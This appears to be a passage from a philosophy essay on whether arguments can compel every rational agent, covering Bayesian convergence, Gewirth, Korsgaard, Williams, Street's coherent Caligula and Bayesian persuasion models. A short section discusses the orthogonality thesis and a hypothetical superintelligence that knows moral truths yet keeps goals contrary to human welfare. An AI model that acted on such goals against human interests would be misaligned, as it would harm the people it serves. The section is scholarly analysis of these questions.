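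The theorem doesn't strictly cover that coin, either. It concerns only what the agents themselves expect to see, and both gave zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 65 percent because they spread their belief over a continuous range of biases. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why those two agents come to agree, and why Laura and Beth do if their barrel has a fixed share of red.

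The condition is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose Tom is certain that each draw has a 30 percent chance of being red, whatever has come before, and Tess is certain that the chance is 75 percent. Both think any finite run of colors is possible, but they disagree about the endless series. Tess is certain that the share of red will settle at 75 percent, and Tom gives this a probability of zero. Tom's beliefs are coherent, yet after a million draws, three quarters of them red, he will still forecast a 30 percent chance of red on the next draw and attribute the extra reds to luck.

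No fixed body of evidence will persuade every agent, even if none of them is dogmatic. If Beth started with a million imaginary white balls instead of 11.5, then after 800 reds in 1,000 draws she would still give the next red less than one chance in a thousand. Enough further draws would persuade her or any other coherent agent with a prior like this, but whatever number a persuader settles on in advance, some such agent will need more. So even when agents reason flawlessly from what they believe, there can be a separate argument that persuades each of them without there being one that persuades them all.

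### Does the evidence permit only one response?

Thin rationality allows Tom's prior and the stubborn version of Beth's. A thick account might rule out both. Whether it rules out all priors except one depends on whether the uniqueness thesis is true.

The American philosopher Richard Feldman defended uniqueness with the case of a detective who has equally strong evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that only one of them did it. She can't reasonably believe it was Lefty or believe it was Righty, so she has to suspend judgment. Roger White compared choosing between two permitted beliefs to tossing a coin. He also imagined pills that make people believe one thing or the other, and argued that if the evidence permitted both beliefs, swallowing a pill would be as good a way of finding the truth as weighing the evidence.

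Philosophers who reject uniqueness are called *permissivists*. Gideon Rosen pointed to juries, whose members can reasonably disagree about a hard case after hearing the same evidence. Miriam Schoenfield answered White by appealing to each person's standards for weighing evidence. A juror who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a pill would, even if she grants that a reasonable colleague has different ones. This is a good answer to White's pill example, but it doesn't help anyone choose between standards.

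If uniqueness is true, thickly rational agents with the same evidence all reach the same conclusion, so they must all accept a claim that their evidence strongly supports. Tom is then irrational, even if he is coherent. But a defender of uniqueness still has to explain which prior is right, and the two neutral priors for the barrel suggest that this is hard.

If the permissivists are right, whether evidence can compel every rational agent depends on how low rational priors can be. Suppose that rational priors for some claim range from 10 to 90 percent, and that new evidence is 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The lowest prior then rises to about 99.9 percent and the highest to about 99.999 percent, so for practical purposes the evidence compels everyone. If rational priors can be as low as you like, no evidence of finite strength will do this. Universally compelling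 evidence therefore requires only a lower limit above zero on rational priors, not uniqueness. Such a limit is easy to believe in for claims about barrels, but harder for a stranger's extraordinary promises. Even where it exists, it constrains only agents' beliefs and not their desires.

### Are mathematics, science and morality arbitrary?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Hallquist compares moral arguments with the age of the earth, on the premise that mathematics and science are objective even though none of their arguments persuades every possible mind. Hallquist meant the comparison to block the inference that mathematics and science are matters of taste if a mind can refuse any proof and a coherent agent can resist any finite body of evidence.

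Hallquist cited the Tortoise's refusal and added that philosophers worry about justifying induction but could just as well worry about justifying deduction. It used to disturb him that some creationists might not be persuaded by any evidence, but it eventually stopped bothering him.

The premise needs some defense, because someone could reply that science rests on faith too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky answered that we can examine our basic assumptions, though only with our present minds. He contrasted this with a sheet of paper with the words "Everything on this sheet is true" followed by a false mass for the helium atom. Nobody could learn about helium from the sheet, because nothing connects it to helium. We can at least explain how a brain that evolved in an orderly world might come to reason fairly well about that world.

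This doesn't refute the minds that expect the future to be unlike the past, since they approve of their own method when they examine it. A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* objected that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you are starting in the right place. That is correct, and it is a reason to doubt that we can prove our starting point to everyone, but it doesn't show that the earth has no definite age. Hallquist's argument succeeds against anyone who rejects moral truth merely because some possible mind would be unmoved by it.

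Morality could still differ from science in another way, because agents might come to agree on the facts without coming to share goals. One of Hallquist's commenters expected all sufficiently sane and intelligent minds to accept relativity and quantum mechanics eventually, but did not expect any argument to persuade a *paperclip maximizer* to value life or beauty. A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The mathematics gives this objection some support, since Blackwell and Dubins proved that agents' probabilities converge, and their theorem has no counterpart for utilities. The maximizer could agree with us about every future observation, including what people will call wrong, and still want only to make paperclips.

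Hallquist's readers disagreed about how to describe such a machine. Some held that it knows what is moral and doesn't care. Others asked how it differs from a creationist, who knows what scientists believe and rejects it. The usual answer was that the creationist is mistaken about the earth, whereas the machine need not be mistaken about anything. But that answer assumes there is no truth about what the machine ought to do, and a moral realist believes there is. Disagreement among rational agents is some evidence against such a truth, because agreement among them is part of our reason for thinking that science has found truths. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a realist can say that an agent that ignores moral reasons is not fully rational, however good its forecasts are.

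## Can reason alone require an agent to set its interests aside?

A paperclip maximizer could agree with us about every future observation and still want only paperclips. Some philosophers think it would still be contradicting itself, because anyone who acts has already committed to respecting other agents. An argument of this kind would bind every agent that is rational even in the thin sense, because it starts only from the fact that the agent acts, and it is hard to see how an agent could reject that premise. The argument would compel in the normative sense, whatever the agent went on to do.

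David Hume and Henry Sidgwick both wanted to show that morality is reasonable, but both admitted that they had no argument to offer some people.

### The knave and the egoist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tried to show that a virtuous life is also in a person's own interest. He thought this was easy for most virtues. Temperance keeps people healthy, good manners make them welcome, and generosity costs the giver no more than any other way of spending money. Hume wrote that even a miser who lends out his income at interest has spent it on gratifying his avarice. Justice was harder because, although no society could survive without respect for property, a *sensible knave* might notice that a particular theft would make him richer without doing society much harm. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy in general, so he follows that rule except when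 he would gain by breaking it.

Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult to find any" that convinces him, but he offered two. Knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

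The first answer is advice about risk, and a careful knave can follow it by cheating less often. It would give him a reason never to cheat only if someone misled him about his chances of arrest. The second answer works only on someone who wants to think well of his own honesty. That person already has an interest in being honest, so Hume isn't asking him to act against his interests. A knave who feels no reluctance about cheating loses nothing he values by cheating.

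In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked whether any argument could bring an egoist, who takes his own happiness as his ultimate end, to aim at everyone's happiness. He found that this depends on how the egoist states his principle. If the egoist says that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, someone can point out that from that point of view his happiness can't matter more than the equal happiness of any other person. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, "there seems no opening for any line of reasoning" that would change his ultimate end. The most anyone can do is show him that helping others will make him happier, and then he will help them as a means to that end.

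G. E. Moore attacked this concession in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought it absurd to call egoism rational, and complained that Sidgwick never defined what it means for an end to be the rational one "for himself". The complaint is fair against an egoist who calls his end rational or good, but an egoist who only says what he is going to do can ignore it.

Sidgwick also noticed that the egoist must explain why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. If the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume had argued, it isn't obvious why one part of the series should care about a later part more than about somebody else's feelings. This makes egoism look less secure, but it doesn't help the moralist, because a person who cares only about the present moment is even harder to argue into benevolence. Sidgwick held that someone could accept benevolence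 as a self-evident principle and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

The egoist escapes by declining to say that his happiness matters from any point of view but his own. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he had an argument that nobody could escape in this way, because everything it needs is already implied when a person acts. He published it in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* follows it from the agent's own point of view, and in full it runs like this:

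1. I act for a purpose, by my own choice.
2. So I regard my purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
6. So I have rights to freedom and well-being.
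7. My sufficient ground for claiming these rights is that I am an agent with purposes.
8. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step 2 has no moral content, and a burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means control over one's own behavior, without violence, coercion or deception. Well-being starts with life and health and extends to education and income. The conclusion requires agents to leave one another's freedom and well-being alone, so a burglar who accepts step 1 has to stop burgling. It also requires agents to help people who can't secure these things for themselves, if they can do so without comparable loss to themselves.

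The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gewirth claimed to prove only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights. If he succeeded, he found an argument that every rational agent rationally ought to accept.

Almost any agent would grant the first four steps. The first problem is in step 5. Suppose Rosa and Karl are adrift at sea with enough water for one. Rosa can think that she must have the water without thinking that Karl ought to let her have it. She may expect him to fight for it, and she may think he would be a fool not to.

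Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* defends the step by contradiction. Suppose Rosa denies that she has any right to freedom and well-being. Then she has to deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering with her freedom and well-being. She therefore has to accept that others may take them away, and so that it is permissible for her not to have them. This contradicts her earlier claim that she must have them.

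Gewirth was replying to the philosopher Martin Golding, who had made two objections. The first was that the "must" and the "may" don't contradict each other, because Rosa's "must" expresses what she needs and the "may" concerns what morality allows. The second was that a prudent amoralist neither asserts nor denies that he has rights, because the word "rights" isn't in his vocabulary. Gewirth called the second objection very acute, and said he had raised it against himself in *Reason and Morality*. He answered that even an amoralist can't do without the word "ought". If something threatens his life, and only one act will save him, he must accept that he ought to do it. So he must accept that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him.

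The amoralist can accept the first of these claims and reject the last. When he says "I ought to do this", he means that doing it would serve his purposes. If "ought" has the same sense in "other people ought not to stop me", the claim is that leaving him alone would serve *their* purposes, which is false if they want the water too. If "ought" has a stronger sense, the claim is that they have a reason to leave him alone whatever their purposes are, which is what Gewirth had to prove.

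Gewirth also pointed to slaves, who claim a right to freedom even though their masters have never agreed to a rule granting it. He was right that a claim can make sense without agreement. But when we accept a slave's claim, we think the master has a moral reason to free the slave. Gewirth needed a claim that rests only on the claimant's own needs.

Once the agent has a genuine right, the inference that everyone else has it too is fairly secure. On Gewirth's argument, he can't say that he has rights because he is unusually intelligent and that duller people therefore lack them. He would have to claim the same rights if he were dull, since he would still be an agent who needs freedom.

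But the agent only has to grant others the same kind of right that he claims for himself. Rosa claims the water because she needs it. To be consistent, she has to admit that Karl can claim it because he needs it. She can admit this and still have no reason to honor his claim, just as a card player can admit that her opponent has every reason to try to win. Gewirth hasn't made her accept anything that Sidgwick's egoist would reject.

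### Valuing humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard began from reflection instead of need. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued roughly as follows:

1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs a reason before she can act.
2. She finds reasons in her *practical identities*, the descriptions under which she values herself. As a mother she has a reason to sit up with a sick child, and as a nurse she has a reason to finish her shift.
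3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs them because she is human, which here means a reflective being that can't act without reasons. So in treating her identities as sources of reasons, she treats her own humanity as valuable.
5. The humanity of other people is the same as hers, so she must value it in them too.

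Someone could resist step 4 by pointing out that we needn't value whatever makes us need things. A patient values painkillers only because she is in pain, and she doesn't have to value the pain. A follower of Kant would answer that humanity is more than a condition that creates needs. On this view, the mother's ends are worth pursuing because she endorses them on reflection, so she is treating her own power of reflection as what makes things worthwhile. That does distinguish her humanity from the patient's pain, but the mother probably thinks that her child's comfort matters whether or not she endorses it.

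The egoist can object again at step 5, saying that his humanity gives reasons only to him and Karl's gives reasons only to Karl. Korsgaard expected this and replied that reasons are public. She modeled her reply on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. If someone calls your name, she wrote, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you now have a reason to stop, even if you decide to walk on. She argued that if you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you will see that you would think your tormentor had a reason to stop, as well as disliking it. You then have to admit that you have a reason to stop too.

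Most people do think like this, which is why the stranger's question so often works. But a person can understand a reason without sharing it. A good chess player understands why her opponent wants to trap her queen, but this gives her no reason to help. An unusual tormentor might also honestly tell the stranger, without contradicting himself, that he would hate it and fight back, but wouldn't think anyone had a reason to spare him.

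If Korsgaard's argument did succeed, it wouldn't require anyone to act against her interests, at least if her interests are what she values on reflection. It would show that she had been mistaken about her interests, because she values other people on reflection and so helping them is one of those interests, even when it leaves her poorer or less healthy.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's strategy is called *constitutivism*. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that it depends on two claims: the norms of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent, and we can't help being agents.

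In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch attacked the second claim by comparing agency to a game. Someone with no reason to play chess has no reason to follow its rules, and the rules can't supply a reason to play. He then imagined a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents must have. On learning that it doesn't count as an agent, it replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." If agency requires valuing humanity, the shmagent is content not to be an agent. Enoch concluded that the constitutivist must still give us a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from the nature of agency.

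Ferrero answered that agency is unlike chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under it, since nobody can play chess, run a shop or leave a party without acting. Second, nobody can step outside agency to ask whether to continue with it, because weighing that question is itself something an agent does. For example, a man deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is deciding whether to suspend his agency for the night. He looks for reasons and, if he finds them, takes the pill as a means to his end, so he follows the standards of agency until he falls asleep. A shmagent who debates with a philosopher likewise demands reasons, while claiming not to care about them, and so undermines his own case.

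Ferrero has a good reply to a shmagent who argues, but being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about it. A prisoner forced to play chess all day still has no reason to want to win. Other defenders of constitutivism have answered differently. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* holds that agency can give reasons to agents even if there is no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that both sides have mistaken where the authority of agency's norms comes from. Either answer might rescue constitutivism as a theory of where reasons come from, but neither would get a reply from a shmagent who sits and smiles silently, like the reader in Nozick's joke.

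Constitutivists have a bigger problem with the first of their two claims, which Ferrero doesn't try to defend. He describes agency very generally, as the capacity to act on reasons, ask for them and give them. Hume's sensible knave is good at all of this. He weighs the risks, keeps most of his promises, and can explain exactly why he breaks the others. If agency requires nothing more, then the knave is fully an agent, and being one gives him no reason to be honest. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025) discusses this complaint, that Kantian theories of agency are empty, under the name "empty formalism". If constitutivists add that an agent must respect other people, then the knave isn't an agent, but he can go on stealing without being one.

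### Do reasons depend on what an agent already wants?

Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to find a commitment that everyone already has. But the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that reasons differ from person to person because people's motives do. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives they already have.

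Someone can want to do something without having a reason to do it. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because his desire to do so depends on a false belief. Deliberation can also create new motives, for instance when someone vividly imagines what an act would be like, but it has to start from something the person cares about. Williams took another example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave, whose male ancestors were all soldiers, is told by his family that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and thinking clearly would not change that. According to Williams, the family's claim is false if it means that Owen himself has a reason to enlist.

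On this view, a cruel man has no reason to be kind if none of his motives could lead him to kindness. Williams was willing to call such a man cruel or selfish. Philosophers have usually wanted to say that the man must also be irrational, and Williams denied only this. If he is right, an agent's reasons must come from what it cares about, so no argument can give every rational agent a reason to act against its interests.

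Korsgaard replied to Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She agreed that a reason must be able to motivate, but only insofar as the person is rational. Rage, grief or depression can stop someone from acting on a reason he has. A man who needs an operation to save his life, and wants to live, may be too frightened to have it, but he still has a reason to have it. When a moral argument fails to motivate someone, it may give him no reason to act, or he may not be fully rational. We can't tell which until we know what rationality requires, so Williams can't use facts about motivation to show that rationality requires nothing moral.

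Korsgaard seems to be right on this narrow point. Williams's test can't settle what rationality requires, but her reply doesn't settle it either. Safaei, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, uses the current names for the thin and thick standards, *structural* and *substantive* rationality. Owen and the cruel man may both be structurally rational. To show that the cruel man falls short substantively, Korsgaard needs an independent argument that he has a reason to be kind, which she tried to provide with the argument from humanity.

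### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to keep the link between reasons and desires without letting reasons vary from person to person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making her desires as coherent and unified as possible by looking for general desires that explain and justify the particular ones. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any situation. If so, the knave has a reason to be honest, because a fully rational version of him would want him to be.

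Smith's evidence was that moral arguments do produce agreement. People once disagreed violently about slavery, but hardly anyone defends it now. This gave him hope that further argument would resolve other disputes, though he accepted that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind he had in mind.

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the opposite view in a 2009 paper on what she called ideally coherent eccentrics. One example, taken from Allan Gibbard, is an *ideally coherent Caligula* who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, including exactly what his victims feel, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning. Street held that he has no reason to stop, because nothing in his own outlook counts against what he does, although the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

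Decision theory confirms that such an agent is possible if rationality is only coherence. Imagine a benevolent agent whose utility is the number of people who escape suffering, and a Caligula who has the same beliefs but the negative of her utilities. If they can either spare four people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of sparing ten, the benevolent agent takes the gamble, because it spares five on average, and Caligula spares the four. His choices are always the reverse of hers, but he is just as coherent. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, then he prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, so his preferences are transitive too. They also meet the other standard conditions for expected utility. So for any coherent agent that an argument persuades to be kind, there is an equally coherent agent with the opposite values, and coherence alone is no reason to choose one set of values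 over the other.

Smith could answer that a fully rational agent's desires must also justify one another. But Caligula's desires are already very unified, because a single general desire explains all the others. Smith would have to add that a desire for suffering is a bad thing to unify one's life around, and the requirement would then include the moral conclusion it was supposed to support.

His evidence about slavery also comes from humans. Hume thought that everyone has "some particle of the dove" mixed in with the wolf and the serpent, and that moral argument depends on this shared sympathy. A real tyrant probably wants company or admiration as well as other people's suffering, and a persuader could start from the desire for company or admiration. We should therefore expect humans to agree even if Street is right, so their agreement tells us little about agents who lack this sympathy.

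### Reasons that bind without moving anyone

Moral realists can accept all of this and still insist that Caligula ought to stop. Enoch, who invented the shmagent, is one of them. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), he defends moral truths that are perfectly objective and don't reduce to natural facts. One argument against such truths begins with the ancient Greeks who thought slavery permissible, whose view would be hard to explain if moral truths were irresistible to anyone who understood them. Enoch replies that realists should not say moral truths are irresistible, and that these Greeks were simply mistaken. He admits that this reply raises a problem about how anyone comes to know moral truths.

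The British philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of reasons in general. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows all the facts, including how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought the man has a decisive reason to choose the ache, whatever he wants. Street thought a fully coherent version of this man has no such reason. Parfit and Street could agree that no argument will change the man's mind and still disagree about whether he is making a mistake. Parfit hoped that, under ideal conditions, nearly everyone would agree about what matters, but he didn't think a reason exists only if it moves people.

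Realists therefore need to keep several questions apart. In *Capturing Moral Universality*, Kashmiri (2024) distinguishes whether moral rules apply to everyone from whether they give everyone a reason to act. Two further questions are whether that reason motivates everyone and whether it outweighs the agent's own interests. Sidgwick thought benevolence was rationally binding but did not think it rational for a man to sacrifice his own happiness to it. A realist who claims that reason requires Caligula to give up what he values most has to hold that moral reasons exist, apply to him, and outweigh his own interests.

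The example of Caligula doesn't refute this position, because realists don't predict that he will listen. But they can't prove it to him either, since he accepts no premise that leads to their conclusion. He might even say that there is a reason to cause suffering and that we fail to see it. Realists answer that we are more certain that suffering is bad than we are of any theory that would make the two views equally credible. Most of us are that certain, but Caligula is just as certain of the opposite, and it isn't clear how a neutral observer could tell which of us is right.

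The same gap between binding an agent and moving it appears in the study of AI. The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that intelligence can vary independently of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it, being very good at finding means to its ends doesn't require a system to have any particular end, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. A moral realist can accept the thesis if she doesn't expect every intelligence that discovers moral truths to act on them.

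*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral laws, any rational agent might recognize them as binding, so an AI could discover and adopt them voluntarily. It would then depart from the values we gave it only where we had got morality wrong. This argument needs a premise that connects recognizing moral laws to adopting them. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* explicitly states one, that moral beliefs constrain final goals. Most people's moral beliefs do constrain their goals, at least to some extent. But the premise has to hold for every sufficiently intelligent agent, and the ideally coherent Caligula is a reason to doubt that it does.

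In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis on similar grounds. A superintelligent system might know what is moral and still have no instrumental reason to change its goals. A machine that wants only paperclips, for example, will usually make fewer of them if it stops wanting them.

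## Can a rational agent be talked into acting against its own interests?

A coherent agent picks the act that it estimates has the highest expected utility, so it never knowingly acts against its interests. To get an agent to act against its interests, a persuader has to mislead it about which act serves them, exploit a flaw in its preferences, or change what it wants. For example, a paperclip maximizer that ignores every moral argument might still hand over its paperclips if someone convinced it, falsely, that doing so would lead to more of them.

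Many apparent sacrifices serve the agent's interests. A man who insures his house for forty years and never has a fire has lost money, but he got the protection he wanted. A shopkeeper who wants a customer to come back gives him a refund when she could have cheated him. Someone who pays $100 for an even chance of $300 may lose the money and still have made a sensible bet. A persuader who talks people into such things has served their interests, even if the act turns out badly. Persuasion is more worrying when the agent, with the same values, would have refused had it known how the persuader chose what to tell it.

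### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent should expect free information to improve its decisions, or at worst to make no difference. Suppose an agent gives probability P(h) to each possible state of the world h, and that act a has utility u(a, h) in that state. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation with possible results e. The theorem, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, prove in much the same way as below, is that:

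Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

The left side is the utility the agent expects if it looks first, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses at once. The proof is short:

1. Let a* be the act that seems best before the observation.
2. After any result e, the agent picks the act that now seems best. By its new probabilities, this act is at least as good as a*, since a* is still available.
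3. Average over the results, weighting each by P(e). The average for a* is just its original expected utility, because Σₑ P(e) P(h | e) = P(h). So looking first does at least as well.

Suppose you think a horse has a 40 percent chance of winning, and a bet on it would win or lose you $1. You don't bet. Then a tipster offers a free forecast. You think he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70 percent chance of winning if he predicts a win and a 10 percent chance if he predicts a loss. If he predicts a win, you bet and expect to gain 40 cents. Otherwise you don't bet. Listening is therefore worth 20 cents to you on average, although you could still lose $1 by following the tip.

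The tipster needn't be honest. If you knew he always predicted the wrong result, his forecasts would be as useful as if he always predicted the right one. You need an accurate idea of how his forecasts relate to the results. An agent with an accurate idea of how every speaker's claims relate to the facts can expect to lose nothing by listening to any of them.

The proof assumes that looking doesn't change anything that an act's success depends on, but threats can violate this assumption. If a blackmailer knows that his victim never opens her mail, he has little to gain by threatening her, so she may do better by leaving her letters sealed.

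The proof also assumes that the agent learns from an observation exactly which of several exclusive possibilities is true. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. An observer can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Whatever the true position, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look 67 percent likely. If a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1, an observer who looks will buy the losing bet and lose 60 cents. She can work this out in advance, so she should refuse to look.

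If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could correct for the problem by inferring that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that she can't know exactly what her evidence is, because her eyesight isn't good enough. Philosophers dispute whether someone can be unsure what her own evidence is. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds another exception, in agents whose probabilities are imprecise, such as "somewhere between 20 and 40 percent".

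### The prosecutor and the judge

Even when the theorem holds, a persuader can gain a lot by influencing a perfectly rational hearer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty, so without further evidence she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time.

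The prosecutor decides what to investigate: which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order. The law makes him report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. If he established the truth in every case, she would convict 30 percent of defendants. He does better with an investigation that always reports "guilty" for the guilty and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. The arithmetic runs as follows:

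- The investigation reports "guilty" for 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of defendants.
- Half of those are guilty, so the judge's probability of guilt is 50 percent, just enough to convict.
- She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

The judge is right about the 30 percent who are guilty and the 40 percent she acquits, so she is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with no investigation. The prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as he could have with the plain truth. The investigation does contain information, but he designed it so that she gains nothing from it.

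The prosecutor's power is limited because a Bayesian judge's probabilities after seeing the evidence must average out to her prior. Here, 0.6 × 50 percent + 0.4 × 0 percent = 30 percent. So the chance of raising her probability to at least t can't exceed her prior divided by t. If she convicted only at 90 percent or above, no investigation could win convictions in more than a third of cases. Similarly, if a hearer thinks a stranger's promise has a one in a thousand chance of being kept, and would act only if she thought it at least 50 percent likely, she should expect honest evidence to persuade her at most once in 500 times. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more than one who can, provided the hearer understands the situation.

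If the prosecutor reports "guilty" every time and the judge believes he has established the truth, she convicts everyone and is right only 30 percent of the time.

| What the prosecutor does | Judge convicts | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Establishes the truth and reports it | 30% | 100% |
| Uses the investigation that suits him best | 60% | 70% |
| Always reports "guilty", and the judge trusts him | 100% | 30% |
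| Always reports "guilty", and the judge knows it | 0% | 70% |

The trusting judge is thinly rational. She follows Bayes' rule and convicts only when conviction seems right to her. She expects, by her own probabilities, that the reports will make her right every time, so Good's theorem holds for her expectations. Those expectations are wrong because she has a false belief about where the reports come from.

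Mild suspicion doesn't protect her. Suppose she gives probability q to his being a liar who always says "guilty" and otherwise believes he is honest. When she hears "guilty", her probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). This is at least 50 percent if q is at most 3/7, so a judge who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is a liar still convicts. Repeated dealings help more, though not against a persuader who needs to succeed only once. If she starts with a suspicion of only 10 percent and he reports "guilty" for several unrelated defendants in a row, she convicts the first two and acquits the third, because an honest prosecutor would rarely report three guilty defendants in a row.

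### Misleading with the truth

A persuader can do the same damage without saying anything false. Nora knows that a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 80 percent of the time, and she thinks these equally likely. Somebody tosses it ten times and gets five heads and five tails. If he tells her the full record, her probability that the coin is weighted falls to about 10 percent:

(0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵) / (0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.10

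Instead, he describes only the five tosses that came up heads. Each report is true, and Nora takes them for the whole record:

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.91

He then offers her a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin is weighted. Having heard five true statements, she buys it. She would have refused it before hearing them, when it was worth 50 cents to her, and she would refuse it if she had the full record, because it would then be worth only 10 cents to her.

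If Nora knew there had been ten tosses and he was mentioning only the heads, she could infer the five tails and return to 10 percent. But if she knows only that he is selective, she has to guess what he left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had modeled speakers who must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. A wary hearer can assume the worst about anything such a speaker could have mentioned and didn't. This works well when she knows what he could have mentioned, but otherwise she will sometimes disbelieve an honest speaker who had nothing more to tell.

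### Persuading by interpretation

Nora's mistake was about which facts she had. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who neither add nor omit facts, but offer a way of interpreting the ones everybody already has. In its main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. If one success rate governs all five, and every rate was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule gives the sixth startup a 4/7 chance of success, or 57 percent. A friend of the entrepreneur says that the entrepreneur has changed since the early failures, so only the last three startups count. The same rule then gives 4/5, or 80 percent.

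Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the known facts more probable. Suppose the true interpretation is the single success rate. It gives this exact run of failures and successes a probability of 1/60, or 1.7 percent. The friend's story gives it 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 percent, because he chose the turning point after seeing where the failures stopped. So the investor would adopt the false interpretation even after hearing both. A persuader can find more turning points in a more random record.

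The requirement that a story fit the facts also limits what a persuader can do. Suppose a broker wants Pat to buy into a mutual fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and that 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have high returns. That gives this fund a 43 percent chance of being good, and Pat invests only if the chance is at least 50 percent. The broker can't persuade him by claiming that only good funds have high returns, because high returns would then occur in at most 20 percent of funds. Pat's own view puts them at 35 percent, so it fits the facts better. The broker's best story is that all good funds and 18.75 percent of bad ones have high returns. This matches Pat's 35 percent and raises the fund's chance of being good to 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent, so Pat invests.

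In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who supplies interpretations without knowing what the hearer will observe. For example, a campaign manager could tell supporters before a debate how to interpret a win and how to interpret a loss.

All these hearers wait for others to supply interpretations and then judge them only by how well they fit the evidence. An ideally coherent agent would have considered every interpretation beforehand and given each a prior. Suppose the investor began 90 percent sure of a single success rate and divided the other 10 percent equally among the four points at which the rate could have changed. Before the friend spoke, she would give the sixth startup a 61 percent chance of success, and his story wouldn't change that forecast because she would already have allowed for it.

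An argument that offers no new evidence can therefore persuade only an agent that hasn't thought of everything. That includes every real person and machine, so an ideal agent with thin rationality could resist more arguments than any of them can.

### Pascal's mugging

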